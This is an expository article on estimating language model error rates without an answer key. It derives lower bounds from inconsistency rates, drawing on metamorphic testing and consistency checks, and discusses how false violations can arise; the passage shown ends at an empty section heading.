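# Inconsistency rates as lower bounds on language model error rates

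## Judging answers without an answer key

The usual way to measure how often a language model is wrong is to ask it a set of questions and compare its answers with an answer key (also called "ground truth" or "labels"). The share of answers that differ from the key is the model's error rate on that set. Often there is no key, but a tester can still look for answers that contradict one another. If a model answers yes both to "Is the shop open on Sundays?" and to "Is the shop closed on Sundays?", the tester can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing the shop's hours. The inconsistency rate measures how often such contradictions occur. It gives a lower bound on the error rate but not an upper bound, because wrong answers can be consistent with each other.

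### Why the key is missing

Some questions have no answer key because the events have not happened yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) released 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve by the end of 2028, and nobody can grade the forecasts themselves until the events happen. A tester could ask about past events instead, but would then need to know that the model's training text did not include the outcomes. For a new kind of event, there may be no suitable past events to ask about. Before 2020, for example, a tester had few pandemics to draw on.

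In other cases the question is too hard for the people who would have to write the answer key. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, started from about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and filtered them down to 500 hard ones in fields from mathematics to science fiction. They built automated validators to screen models' answers, mainly by ruling out false ones before human experts review the rest. The validators are often wrong, as Nie and colleagues warn. Even to compare validators with one another, they had to use a different set of questions that had an answer key.

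The most common reason is cost. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that a company used to collect labelled examples to train its own model, and could hold some back for testing. A company that builds on a ready-made model skips that step, so it has no labels left over, yet it may need to test millions of inputs to be confident in its product.

Finally, some models learn from their own output with nobody grading it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which the model answers each question many times and training favours replies that match the most common answer, which is treated as correct. More samples make the vote more stable but do not help when the answer the model gives most often is wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that, without outside supervision,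 these cases generally cannot be distinguished from those where it is right. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, build consistency into training with an algorithm that searches for labels that predict one another well and break no simple logical rule, such as the rule that two different answers to one arithmetic problem cannot both be right. They designed it for tasks where human supervision is difficult or impossible to get, so the people running the training cannot easily check the results.

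### Relations, probes and violations

A consistency relation is a condition that the correct answers to two or more related questions must satisfy. A probe is one group of related questions that a tester puts to the model to test one such relation. If the model's answers break the relation, the probe is a violation. The violation rate, which is another name for the inconsistency rate, is the share of probes that are violations. Four relations come up again and again in the literature:

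| Relation | Example of a probe | Condition on the correct answers | Answers that violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Do penguins lay eggs?" "Are penguins egg-laying animals?" | Both are the same | Yes, no |
| Negation | "Is it true that cats are mammals?" "Is it false that cats are mammals?" | One is yes and the other no | Yes, yes |
| Implication | "Is Lyon in France?" "Is Lyon in Europe?" | If the first is yes, so is the second | Yes, no |
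| Transitivity | "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?" "Is the Danube longer than the Thames?" "Is the Nile longer than the Thames?" | If the first two are yes, so is the third | Yes, yes, no |

A model that breaks the relation on 30 of 200 probes has a violation rate of 15%. The violation rate is the share of probes violated, and each probe holds two or more answers. The error rate is the share of single answers that are wrong, so the 15% can't be read directly as an error rate.

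Published consistency scores do not always measure the violation rate, so their definitions are worth checking. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four logical or grammatical rewordings, and ran several models on them in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with its extra reasoning switched off, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but scored only 60.3% on "family consistency". A family counts as consistent only if all five answers match the key, so five wrong answers that agreed with each other would count as inconsistent. The two percentages still place the violation rate between 38.6% and 39.7%. Every family with five right answers also has a right base answer, so the difference between the percentages, 38.6%, is the share of families with a right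 base answer and at least one wrong answer to a rewording. Each of those families contains a contradiction. The remaining 1.1%, where the base answer was wrong, may or may not contain one.

Larger models do not reliably score better. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compares models of different sizes within three families and finds that scores on transitivity, and on implication from a specific fact to a broader one, often fall as model size increases.

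### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software engineers had to check answers without an answer key long before language models existed. A "test oracle" is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work of 1978. The problem is worst for programs that people write because they don't know the answer. One early remedy was to have a second team write the same program independently and compare the two outputs, but this roughly doubles the work and fails when both teams make the same mistake.

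Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking a program's outputs against each other. Testers at the time usually set aside tests that had found no fault, but Chen and colleagues used them as the starting point for further tests. They chose the word "metamorphic" because the new tests evolve from the old ones. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, so the tester can swap the two ends and run the program again. The tester can also pick a point along the route and run the program on each part separately, since the lengths of the two parts must add up to the whole. In the worked example, a single faulty line makes the program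 return a distance of 34 for one trip. That distance looks plausible on its own, but comparing it with the results for the return trip and the two part-trips reveals the fault.

Engineers use the term "metamorphic relation" for a condition of this kind, which links the outputs of several runs. The consistency relations in the table above are metamorphic relations applied to questions and answers.

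Researchers were slow to apply the method to language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature from 1998 to June 2024 for papers that tested language software with explicitly stated relations. They looked through 1,024 papers and kept 44, all from 2018 or later. An influential early paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), introduced a testing method called CheckList. Two of its three types of test need no labels. One alters a text in a way that should leave the model's answer unchanged, and the other alters it in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) added relations over longer chains of inputs, including transitivity. The field grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and by May 2026 Zheng,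 Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, could review 93 studies that combine the two subjects.

In one test, Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence follows from another, then paraphrased the input and asked again. GPT-4 replied "neutral" (no clear logical link) the first time and "entailment" (it follows) the second. The paraphrase relation requires the same reply to both, so the test reports a fault. Cho and colleagues had to read the sentences to establish that the first reply was correct, but the test didn't need that information to detect the fault.

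### If P holds of the questions, Q holds of the true answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a general form for cases in which the truth is beyond human knowledge and not merely expensive to look up. They consider a model *f* that turns a question *x* into an answer *f*(*x*), and they assume that every question has a true answer *y*, even if nobody knows it. A consistency rule then consists of two predicates, that is, two conditions that are either met or not met:

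- *P* is a condition on the questions, and a human must be able to check it. Example: "the second event cannot fail to happen if the first one happens."
- *Q* is a condition on the answers. Example: "the second probability is at least as high as the first."

The rule is valid if, whenever *P* holds of the questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *Q* holds of their true answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all questions,

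*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

The true answers do not appear in this formula. The tester checks *P* by reading the questions and *Q* by reading the model's answers. The rule only has to be valid, meaning that whenever *P* holds of the questions, *Q* holds of their true answers. If every answer in a probe were correct, the model's answers would be the true answers, so *Q* would hold of them. When *P* holds but *Q* fails, at least one answer must therefore be wrong, though the tester cannot tell which from this test alone.

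Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with football. To be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive the group stage to win the cup. The check does not measure whether 50% was a sensible forecast for the title.

They applied the scheme to chess engines far stronger than any human, to forecasts and to legal decisions. In the legal test, they had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made the suspects' criminal records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Nobody has an answer key for bail decisions, but the tester can still call these cases errors by assuming that a worse record never justifies a more lenient decision. Unlike the World Cup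 rule, which is a matter of logic, this assumption is a principle of law or fairness, and someone who rejected it would have no reason to call the 78 cases errors.

### Soundness and completeness

A consistency test is sound if every violation it finds is a real mistake, and complete if every mistake shows up as a violation. Fluri and colleagues aimed for soundness by using rules that should hold without exception, and accepted that they would find fewer mistakes. Looser rules that hold most of the time catch more mistakes, but someone then has to separate the real ones from the false alarms.

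Barr and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Fluri and colleagues. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A test that never raises a false alarm is therefore "sound" for Fluri and colleagues and "complete" for Barr and colleagues. Fluri and colleagues' usage is more convenient here because the subject is what violations reveal.

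A consistency check can be sound if its rules are valid and the answers are compared carefully, but it can't be complete. In the negation probe about cats, the correct answers are yes and no. A model that answers no and yes is wrong both times but still passes, because its answers are opposite. In 1998, Chen and colleagues noted the same asymmetry in an older technique, Manuel Blum's program checkers, which reject only wrong outputs but may still accept some wrong ones.

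People can also pass a consistency test while giving wrong answers. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written and which a woman had written. Annotators could not rank post A above post B and also B above A. Their labels never broke this rule, yet only 60% of the labels on the test set were correct. For the same reason, *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), which checks whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its opposite sum to one, does not use its results to rank models by factual performance. A violation of a valid relation proves that at least one answer in the probe is wrong, but answers that satisfy the relation may still contain errors.

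## How a violated relation gives a lower bound on error

### One violation means at least one wrong answer

The correct answers to a probe satisfy its consistency relation, so if a model's answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

The proof has three premises:

1. Each question in the probe has exactly one correct answer.
2. The relation holds of those correct answers.
3. The tester has read and compared the model's answers correctly.

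If a premise fails, the tester may report a false violation. The first premise rules out requests such as "Name a prime number", because a model can answer 7 one time and 11 the next and be right both times. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, apply the argument to programs that language models write. They assume that every task has a correct program that always gives the same output for the same input.

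"Correct" also has to mean equal to the answer key, not just close to it. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models explore photographs of real rooms and then answer questions about the layout. One kind of probe asks for two distances and then asks which is shorter. Suppose the true distances are 1.0 and 1.1 metres, and the marker accepts any estimate within 10%. If a model estimates 1.08 and 1.02 metres but says the first distance is shorter, it contradicts itself, yet the marker would accept all three answers. Liu and colleagues discarded questions whose answers lay close to the boundary between one answer and another. In their results, every probe that broke its relation included at least one wrong answer, as the proof predicts.

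### From a count of violations to an error rate

Let *W* be the number of wrong answers in a probe. *W* is at least 1 in every violated probe and at least 0 in every other probe, so its average over all probes is at least the violation rate *V*. Each probe has *k* answers, and dividing by *k* turns wrong answers per probe into an error rate *e*:

*e* ≥ *V*/*k*

In the earlier example of 30 violations in 200 probes, with two answers per probe, at least 30 of the model's 400 answers are wrong, so its error rate on them is at least 7.5%. If each probe had three answers, as in a test of transitivity, the same violation rate would give a bound of 5%. When probes differ in size, the tester can divide the number of violations by the total number of answers. When probes share answers, the formula counts a shared answer once for every probe it belongs to, so finding the number of distinct wrong answers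 requires a different calculation.

The bound is exact if every violated probe contains one wrong answer and the other probes contain none. It is too low if wrong answers fit together and pass the test. With a yes/no question and its negation, a violation always means one right answer and one wrong one, so the error rate is exactly

*e* = *V*/2 + *B*,

where *B* is the share of probes on which both answers are wrong. The tester can measure *V* but not *B*.

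The bound is also too low if one violation contains several wrong answers. A model that answers yes to "Is Geneva in France?" and no to "Is Geneva in Europe?" has violated the implication relation once but made two mistakes. Such double errors are common in free text. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) examined pairs of contradictory sentences that ChatGPT had written, and human annotators judged both sentences false in 63.1% of the pairs. Across all the pairs, that is an average of 1.63 false sentences per pair, so counting one error per pair misses almost 40% of the false sentences.

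Both kinds of loss can occur in the same test. Liu and colleagues also asked pairs of questions about how a room looks from an imagined position. The second question in each pair swaps the standpoint and the object faced, so the correct answers are mirror images. A model that guesses at random would violate this relation in about 75% of pairs. If each question has four options, it would also be wrong on 75% of the questions, but the bound is only 37.5%.

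Claude Opus 5.5 violated the relation on 8 of the 53 pairs (15.1%) when it had to navigate the room itself. Each violation means at least one answer in the pair is wrong, so at least 8 of its 106 answers (7.5%) were wrong. It scored 72.0% on all the benchmark's perspective questions, including those outside the 53 pairs, an error rate of 28%. It had no violations on the 84 distance probes, so the bound there is zero, but it got about one in eight of the benchmark's relative-distance questions wrong.

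### Asking the same question twice

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. This gives the tester a very simple consistency relation, since the correct answer to a question does not change between one asking and the next. Let *I* be the probability that two sampled answers to a question disagree, and let *e* be the probability that a single sampled answer is wrong. Valentin and colleagues call *I* the model's "incoherence" and prove that

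*I* ≤ 2*e*.

In their setting, the two answers are the outputs of two programs that a model has written for the same task, run on the same randomly chosen input. A longer version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives the full proof. If the two outputs differ, the first is wrong or the second is wrong. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and each of these events has probability *e*. Rearranging the theorem gives *e* ≥ *I*/2, which is the *V*/*k* bound with *k* = 2.

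A similar inequality holds for two different models. Jiang and Baek (2022) point out in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that two neural networks that differ only in the randomness of their training can disagree at any rate from zero to twice their average error.

If the two samples are independent, meaning that the first has no influence on the second, a tester can do better than *I*/2. The probability that both are correct is then (1 − *e*)². Two correct answers always agree, so the probability of agreement, 1 − *I*, is at least (1 − *e*)². Taking square roots and rearranging gives

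*e* ≥ 1 − √(1 − *I*).

This is exact when two wrong answers never coincide. At the other extreme are yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always coincide because there is only one way to be wrong. Two samples then disagree only if one is right and the other wrong, so *I* = 2*e*(1 − *e*). Solving for *e* and taking the smaller solution gives

*e* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2*I*))/2.

Madani, Pennock and Flake derived this second formula in *Co-Validation* (2004) for pairs of separately trained classifiers. They note that the equation's larger solution, (1 + √(1 − 2*I*))/2, is a valid but rarely useful upper limit. If *I* = 0.36, the two solutions are about 0.235 and 0.765, because a model that is right 76.5% of the time disagrees with itself as often as one that is wrong 76.5% of the time. If *I* = 0, the upper limit is 1, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

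Multiple-choice questions fall between these extremes. With *L* options there are *L* − 1 wrong answers, and two wrong samples coincide with a probability of at least 1/(*L* − 1). The resulting formula is

*e* ≥ ((*L* − 1)/*L*) × (1 − √(1 − *L* × *I*/(*L* − 1))).

The same algebra appears in a classic result by Cover and Hart on the smallest error any classifier could achieve. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses this result to estimate how well an eavesdropper could use encrypted traffic to identify the websites a person visits. Setting *L* = 2 gives the yes/no formula, and letting *L* grow without limit gives 1 − √(1 − *I*).

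The table works out each bound for a model whose sampled answers disagree 36% of the time:

| What the tester can assume | Lower bound on *e* | Value at *I* = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three premises | *I*/2 | 0.18 |
| Independent samples | 1 − √(1 − *I*) | 0.20 |
| Independent samples, four options | ¾ × (1 − √(1 − 4*I*/3)) | about 0.209 |
| Independent samples, yes/no answers | (1 − √(1 − 2*I*))/2 | about 0.235 |

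For open-ended questions, the bound is tighter when wrong answers coincide less often. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, two of its answers to the same question will differ 51% of the time if no two wrong answers are alike, but only 42% of the time if all of them are. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem are identical, which it calls the "collision index". In two separate comparisons of models with and without step-by-step reasoning, the index was higher with reasoning on all five sets of problems. Reasoning also leaves fewer errors to compare (in one case, 25 problems qualified with it and 117 without), so the study had to control for the difference in problems. If the effect is general, a given error rate produces less disagreement in a reasoning model, and 1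 − √(1 − *I*) underestimates the error rate by more. The tester can't measure the index to correct for this without knowing which answers are wrong.

*I* usually varies from question to question, but the tester can still put its average into any of these formulas and get a lower bound on the average error rate. Each formula is convex (its curve bends upwards), so the average of its outputs is never below the output for the average input (Jensen's inequality). Madani and colleagues used this step to get from single cases to an overall error rate.

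Computing a bound for each question and then averaging can give a higher bound than using the average inconsistency. Suppose one yes/no question always gets the same answer (*I* = 0) and another's answers split evenly (*I* = 0.5). Their average inconsistency of 0.25 gives a bound of about 0.146, while their separate bounds of 0 and 0.5 average 0.25. However, this method requires many samples per question. With two samples, the observed disagreement on a question is either 0 or 1, and the formula 1 − √(1 − *I*) would imply that the model always gets a question wrong if its two answers disagree.

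The bound *I*/2 holds even when samples are not independent, but the formula 1 − √(1 − *I*) can then overstate the error rate. For example, some methods read off a model's provisional answer at several points in a single chain of reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) notes that these readings share most of their history and tend to be wrong together, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. If the early reading is always wrong and the late one always right, the two always disagree, so *I* = 1. The formula then gives an error rate of 100%, although half the readings are correct. The bound *I*/2 gives 50%, which is the average error rate of the two readings.

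### Allowing for sampling error

If a model breaks the relation on 180 of 1,000 two-answer probes, at least 180 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, so the error rate is at least 9%. This bound requires no statistics because it covers only the answers collected. It may not hold for a larger pool from which the probes were randomly sampled, because the sample may by chance have a higher rate of violations than the pool.

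Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of chance. For *N* independent probes, the probability that the observed violation rate exceeds the true rate by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*Nt*²). Setting this to 5% and solving for *t* gives

*t* = √(ln 20 / (2*N*)),

which is about 0.0387 for *N* = 1,000. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is at least 18% − 3.87% = 14.13%, and that the error rate is at least half of that, about 7.1%. Hoeffding's inequality is simple but cautious. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 8.0% for the same data.

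The margin above is one-sided, because only an overestimate of the violation rate could make the lower bound false. Valentin and colleagues give a two-sided guarantee, which needs ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²) samples to estimate *I* to within *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 samples. The one-sided version drops the factor of 2 inside the logarithm and needs 600.

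The sharper formulas work the same way, since each rises with *I*. Suppose a tester asks each of 1,000 randomly chosen questions twice and finds disagreement on 36%. The 95% lower limit for *I* is about 0.321. Using this limit in the three main formulas lowers the bounds from 0.18, 0.20 and 0.235 to about 0.161, 0.176 and 0.201.

A small sample can make the lower limit uninformative. Claude Opus 5.5 violated the relation on 15.1% of 53 mirrored pairs, but Hoeffding's margin is 16.8 percentage points, so the lower limit is zero. If we treat the pairs as a random sample, the exact calculation still gives a violation rate of at least 7.7%, and so an error rate of at least 3.9%. Even without that assumption, at least 8 of the 106 answers are wrong.

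Valentin and colleagues also show that 59 independent comparisons without a disagreement are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that *I* is at most 5%. This does not give an upper bound on the error rate.

These calculations assume that the probes are independent. A hundred probes made from one template or short story may all fail for the same reason, in which case the true margin is wider than the formula gives. One remedy is to treat each template or story as a single unit.

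A tester can estimate *I* by asking a question *n* times and taking the share of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of answers that disagree. This estimate is right on average for any *n* of two or more. Valentin and colleagues instead pick two programs at random from the *m* they have collected. They sometimes pick the same program twice, which can't produce a disagreement, so with ten programs their estimate of *I* is 10% too low on average. For a lower bound, this error is on the safe side.

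*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) studies a related quantity, the chance that a single answer differs from the model's most common answer to the same question. With *m* questions and *n* samples of each, the paper's bound on the expected squared error has terms that shrink as 1/*m*, 1/*n* and 1/(*mn*). Adding questions therefore does not reduce the 1/*n* term, which depends only on the number of samples per question.

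### Which answers the bound covers

The error rate in *e* ≥ *V*/*k* is an average over every question in the probes. Usually the tester cares about only some of these questions and generated the rest from them as paraphrases, negations or other variants. In the example with 180 violations, suppose each probe consists of an original question and its negation. The 180 wrong answers could all be answers to the negations, with no mistakes on the originals. They could also all be answers to the originals, whose error rate would then be at least 18%.

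Gu and Chen's test of GPT-5.4-mini shows that errors can be split very unevenly among the questions in a family. At least 38.6% of the five-question families contained a contradiction, so the model's error rate over all five positions was at least 7.7%. That bound does not apply to the base questions alone, where the error rate was only 1.1%.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves a corresponding result for models that answer with probabilities. If such a model is calibrated, then events to which it gives a probability of 70%, for example, happen 70% of the time. If a model's probabilities for "A" and "not A" add up to 1.19 on average, the two sets of answers can't both be calibrated. But there is always a possible set of outcomes for which the answers about A are perfectly calibrated and all the error is in the answers about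 "not A". Kato concludes that no such test can attribute the error to a chosen question without further assumptions about the other questions.

If the average error rate over two groups is at least 9%, at least one of the groups has an error rate of 9% or more. Measuring or assuming the error rate of one group also gives a lower bound for the other. In a test with two-answer probes, the error rates on the originals and on the variants must add up to at least *V*. If *V* is 18% and the tester grades the variants and finds an error rate of 5%, the error rate on the originals is at least 13%.

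The bound also depends on how the tester chose the probes. Fluri and colleagues first looked for inconsistent chess evaluations in randomly generated positions, then used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps altering the most promising candidates. For the strongest engine setting they tried, the genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many failures. Every failure it finds is real, but the violation rate from this search gives a bound only for the positions the search produced.

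Unanswered questions fall outside the bound as well. Liu and colleagues evaluate a probe only if the model has answered every question in it. GPT-6.1 Terra attempted 60.8% of the benchmark's answerable questions when exploring by itself, so its violation rate of 10.3% on mirrored pairs leaves out many of the questions that were hard enough for it to decline.

When the tester samples a question repeatedly, *e* is the error rate of a single sampled answer. Many systems instead return the most common of several samples, and the accuracy of that vote can be very different. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) therefore defines one accuracy as the share of all single answers that are correct and another as the share of cases in which the vote is correct.

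Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time. Two samples then disagree 32% of the time, and the yes/no formula gives the exact error rate of 20%. Voting over several samples lowers the error. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the most likely answer wins the vote with probability at least 1 − *δ* once the number of samples reaches 2 ln(1/*δ*)/Δ², where Δ is the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. Here Δ is 0.6, so with 17 samples the vote is right at least 95% of the time. If the model were correct only 40% of the time, two samples would disagree 48% of the time, the formula would give a bound of 40%, and a vote over many samples would almost always be wrong.

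Disagreement between samples therefore can't replace a test of the vote. To get a bound for a system that votes, a tester can first take the vote on each question in a probe, then check whether the winning answers violate the relation.

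## Violations that are not errors

The bound *e* ≥ *V*/*k* relies on every violation containing at least one wrong answer. A false violation contains none, so counting it can raise the bound above the true error rate. Suppose a model answers all 400 questions in 200 pairs correctly, but 10 pairs break their relation because the tester wrote them badly. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2.5%, when the true rate is zero. False violations can occur when the relation does not hold between the correct answers, when a question has more than one correct answer, or when the tester compares the answers wrongly.

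### Rewordings that change the question

If a rewording changes a question's meaning, the two versions may not have the same correct answer. In an extreme case from Cho and colleagues, an edit meant to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" A model that answers "Santiago" to the first and "unknown" to the second has made no mistake.

Small differences in meaning between paraphrases are harder to notice. "The movie was superb" is slightly stronger praise than "The movie was great", so a model that scores sentiment on a numerical scale may be right to score them differently. Testers often have a language model write the paraphrases. *Say It Another Way* (2025) warns that unless someone checks the paraphrases, nobody can tell whether answers differ because of the tested model or because of flawed paraphrases.

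The problem also occurs in programming, where "same meaning" has an exact definition. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 39 edits that four publications had presented as leaving a program's behaviour unchanged. They checked up to 20 examples of each edit by hand and found that 23 of the edits changed what the program does.

Careful filtering reduces the number of false violations. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five people judged whether the questions in each of 1,072 pairs had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with an automatic filter on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. However, a few bad pairs can still produce a large share of the violations. If 3% of pairs differ in meaning and the violation rate is 5%, as many as three in five violations could be false. A tester who knows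 that at most 3% of pairs differ in meaning can subtract 3% from the violation rate, which leaves a lower bound of (5% − 3%)/2 = 1% on the error rate.

### Questions with two correct answers

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with the question "What is the most common type of rock in Earth's crust?" Mafic rocks (dark rocks such as basalt) are the most common in the oceanic crust, and granite is the most common in the continental crust. A model that gives one answer the first time and the other the next violates the relation, but both answers are defensible.

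Ambiguous questions are common. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 50% of natural queries are ambiguous, and they put the share at about 16% in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions not written to be ambiguous. They also tested measures of a model's uncertainty, including one based on how much its sampled answers differ in meaning. High uncertainty predicted errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones.

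Other researchers treat disagreement between answers to rephrased questions as evidence of ambiguity rather than error. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes this strategy as widely used but flawed, because a model has to interpret an ambiguous question before rephrasing it, and so settles on one meaning. In a consistency test, the original would then have two correct answers and the paraphrase only one. The tester can prevent this by asking about "the continental crust" in the original question.

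### Answers that only look different

A program can compare yes/no answers exactly, but with free text the tester has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a small language model that scores how similar two texts are. They counted two answers as equivalent if the score was above 0.8 and as different if it was below 0.4. The method sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another phrase that meant the same thing, and so reported a violation where the tested model had given the same answer twice.

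Larger models also make mistakes of this kind. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), language models scored lists of five answers by how well the answers agreed in meaning. On 100 lists, their scores exactly matched those of two human experts only 66% of the time, though 91% were within one point. Short answers are much easier to compare. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 checked 70,431 model answers to questions with whole-number solutions against an answer key, and its verdicts agreed with exact matching rules 99.31% of the time. A tester can therefore avoid most comparison errors by asking for a number or a choice from a fixed list.

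Zheng and colleagues note that a violation may reflect ordinary randomness in a model's answers instead of a genuine defect. The difference matters to an engineer looking for something to fix, but the violation still indicates an error, because an answer that is wrong by chance counts towards the error rate.

### Preferences that go in circles

Transitivity holds for the lengths of rivers because each river has a single length, but some comparisons are not transitive. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A model that gives these three answers violates transitivity, but all three answers are correct.

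Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a tenant compares three flats on rent, size and location, and always prefers the flat that is better on two of the three:

| | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Best | Second | Worst |
| Flat B | Second | Worst | Best |
| Flat C | Worst | Best | Second |

The tenant prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, without making a mistake in any comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for cycles in human preferences: different attributes dominate different comparisons. The standard statistical model of preferences, Bradley–Terry, gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses newer models that can.

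This matters for tests of language models that judge which of two texts is better. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models compare every pair in sets of four answers. They found cycles in 5.0% of sets for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which they attribute mainly to random error. But they assume in their mathematical argument that the four answers have a true ranking, so they cannot use it to show that one exists.

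There is separate evidence that judges make real mistakes. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found non-transitive preferences in two older judges, in 4% to 8% of cases for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Part of the cause was position bias, meaning that the judge's choice depended on the order in which it saw the two texts. The order does not affect which text is better, so a judge that changes its choice when the texts are swapped has made an error even if preferences are not transitive. Cycles give a lower bound on error only if the tester assumes that a true ranking exists. A tester who doubts this can instead check whether swapping the texts changes the judge's choice.

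### How often violations are false

The largest check of reported violations comes from Cho and colleagues. They collected 191 relations from the literature, implemented 36 of them, and applied these to four tasks:

- answering questions about a passage
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- scoring the sentiment of a text
- naming the relation between two people or things in a text

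The study ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 (a November 2023 version), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. All three models are now old, so their violation rates are weak evidence about current models.

On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of its tests (median 15%). GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%). Rates varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%. The models almost never broke the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A does not contradict C. They did worst when the tester swapped the two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, which should produce the opposite relation.

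Three of the researchers then checked 937 violations by hand (the paper's results section gives 967) and judged about 62% to be real. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports that the share of false violations ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A high violation rate did not always come with a large share of false violations, since the relation with the 80% violation rate had few.

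Faulty edits to the input were the most common cause of false violations. Some edits changed the meaning too much, as with "apitpul", and others changed it too little. For example, one relation removes keywords and requires the answer to change, so it produces a false violation if the remaining text still supports the original answer.

Most of the other false violations came from how answers were compared. In question answering, 31% of false violations arose because the similarity score did not match "unknown" with an equivalent reply. In relation naming, 24% arose because several answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no comparison problems, because it allows only three replies.

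Repeating a test does not reliably separate real violations from false ones. Cho and colleagues repeated every violated test nine times. Among violations caused by faulty edits, 46% recurred in all nine repeats, compared with 21% of real violations. A faulty edit is present in every run, whereas a model may make a real mistake in only some of them.

### Comparison with an answer key

The datasets included an answer key for the original inputs, but not for the edited ones. Cho and colleagues used it to sort the tests into four groups:

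| Relation | Original answer | Share of tests | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Correct | About 53% | Neither method found an error |
| Satisfied | Wrong | About 27% | The key revealed an error that the relation missed |
| Violated | Correct | About 11% | The answer to the edited input is wrong, or the violation is false |
| Violated | Wrong | About 10% | Both methods found a problem |

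The shares are rounded averages, so they add up to slightly more than 100%. According to the key, the original answer was wrong in about 37% of all tests, but only about 10% of all tests had both a wrong original answer and a violation. The consistency tests therefore missed almost three-quarters of the wrong original answers. But the 11% group shows that they can also find errors in answers the key does not cover.

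A false violation contains no wrong answer, so it should always fall into the 11% group. If the key were fully reliable, at most 11 of every 21 violations, or about half, could be false. But the key was not fully reliable in the relation-naming task, where the dataset often listed several correct relations for an input and Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the key. By this key, 87% of the original answers were wrong, but some of those were probably correct relations that weren't picked.

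### Correcting the bound

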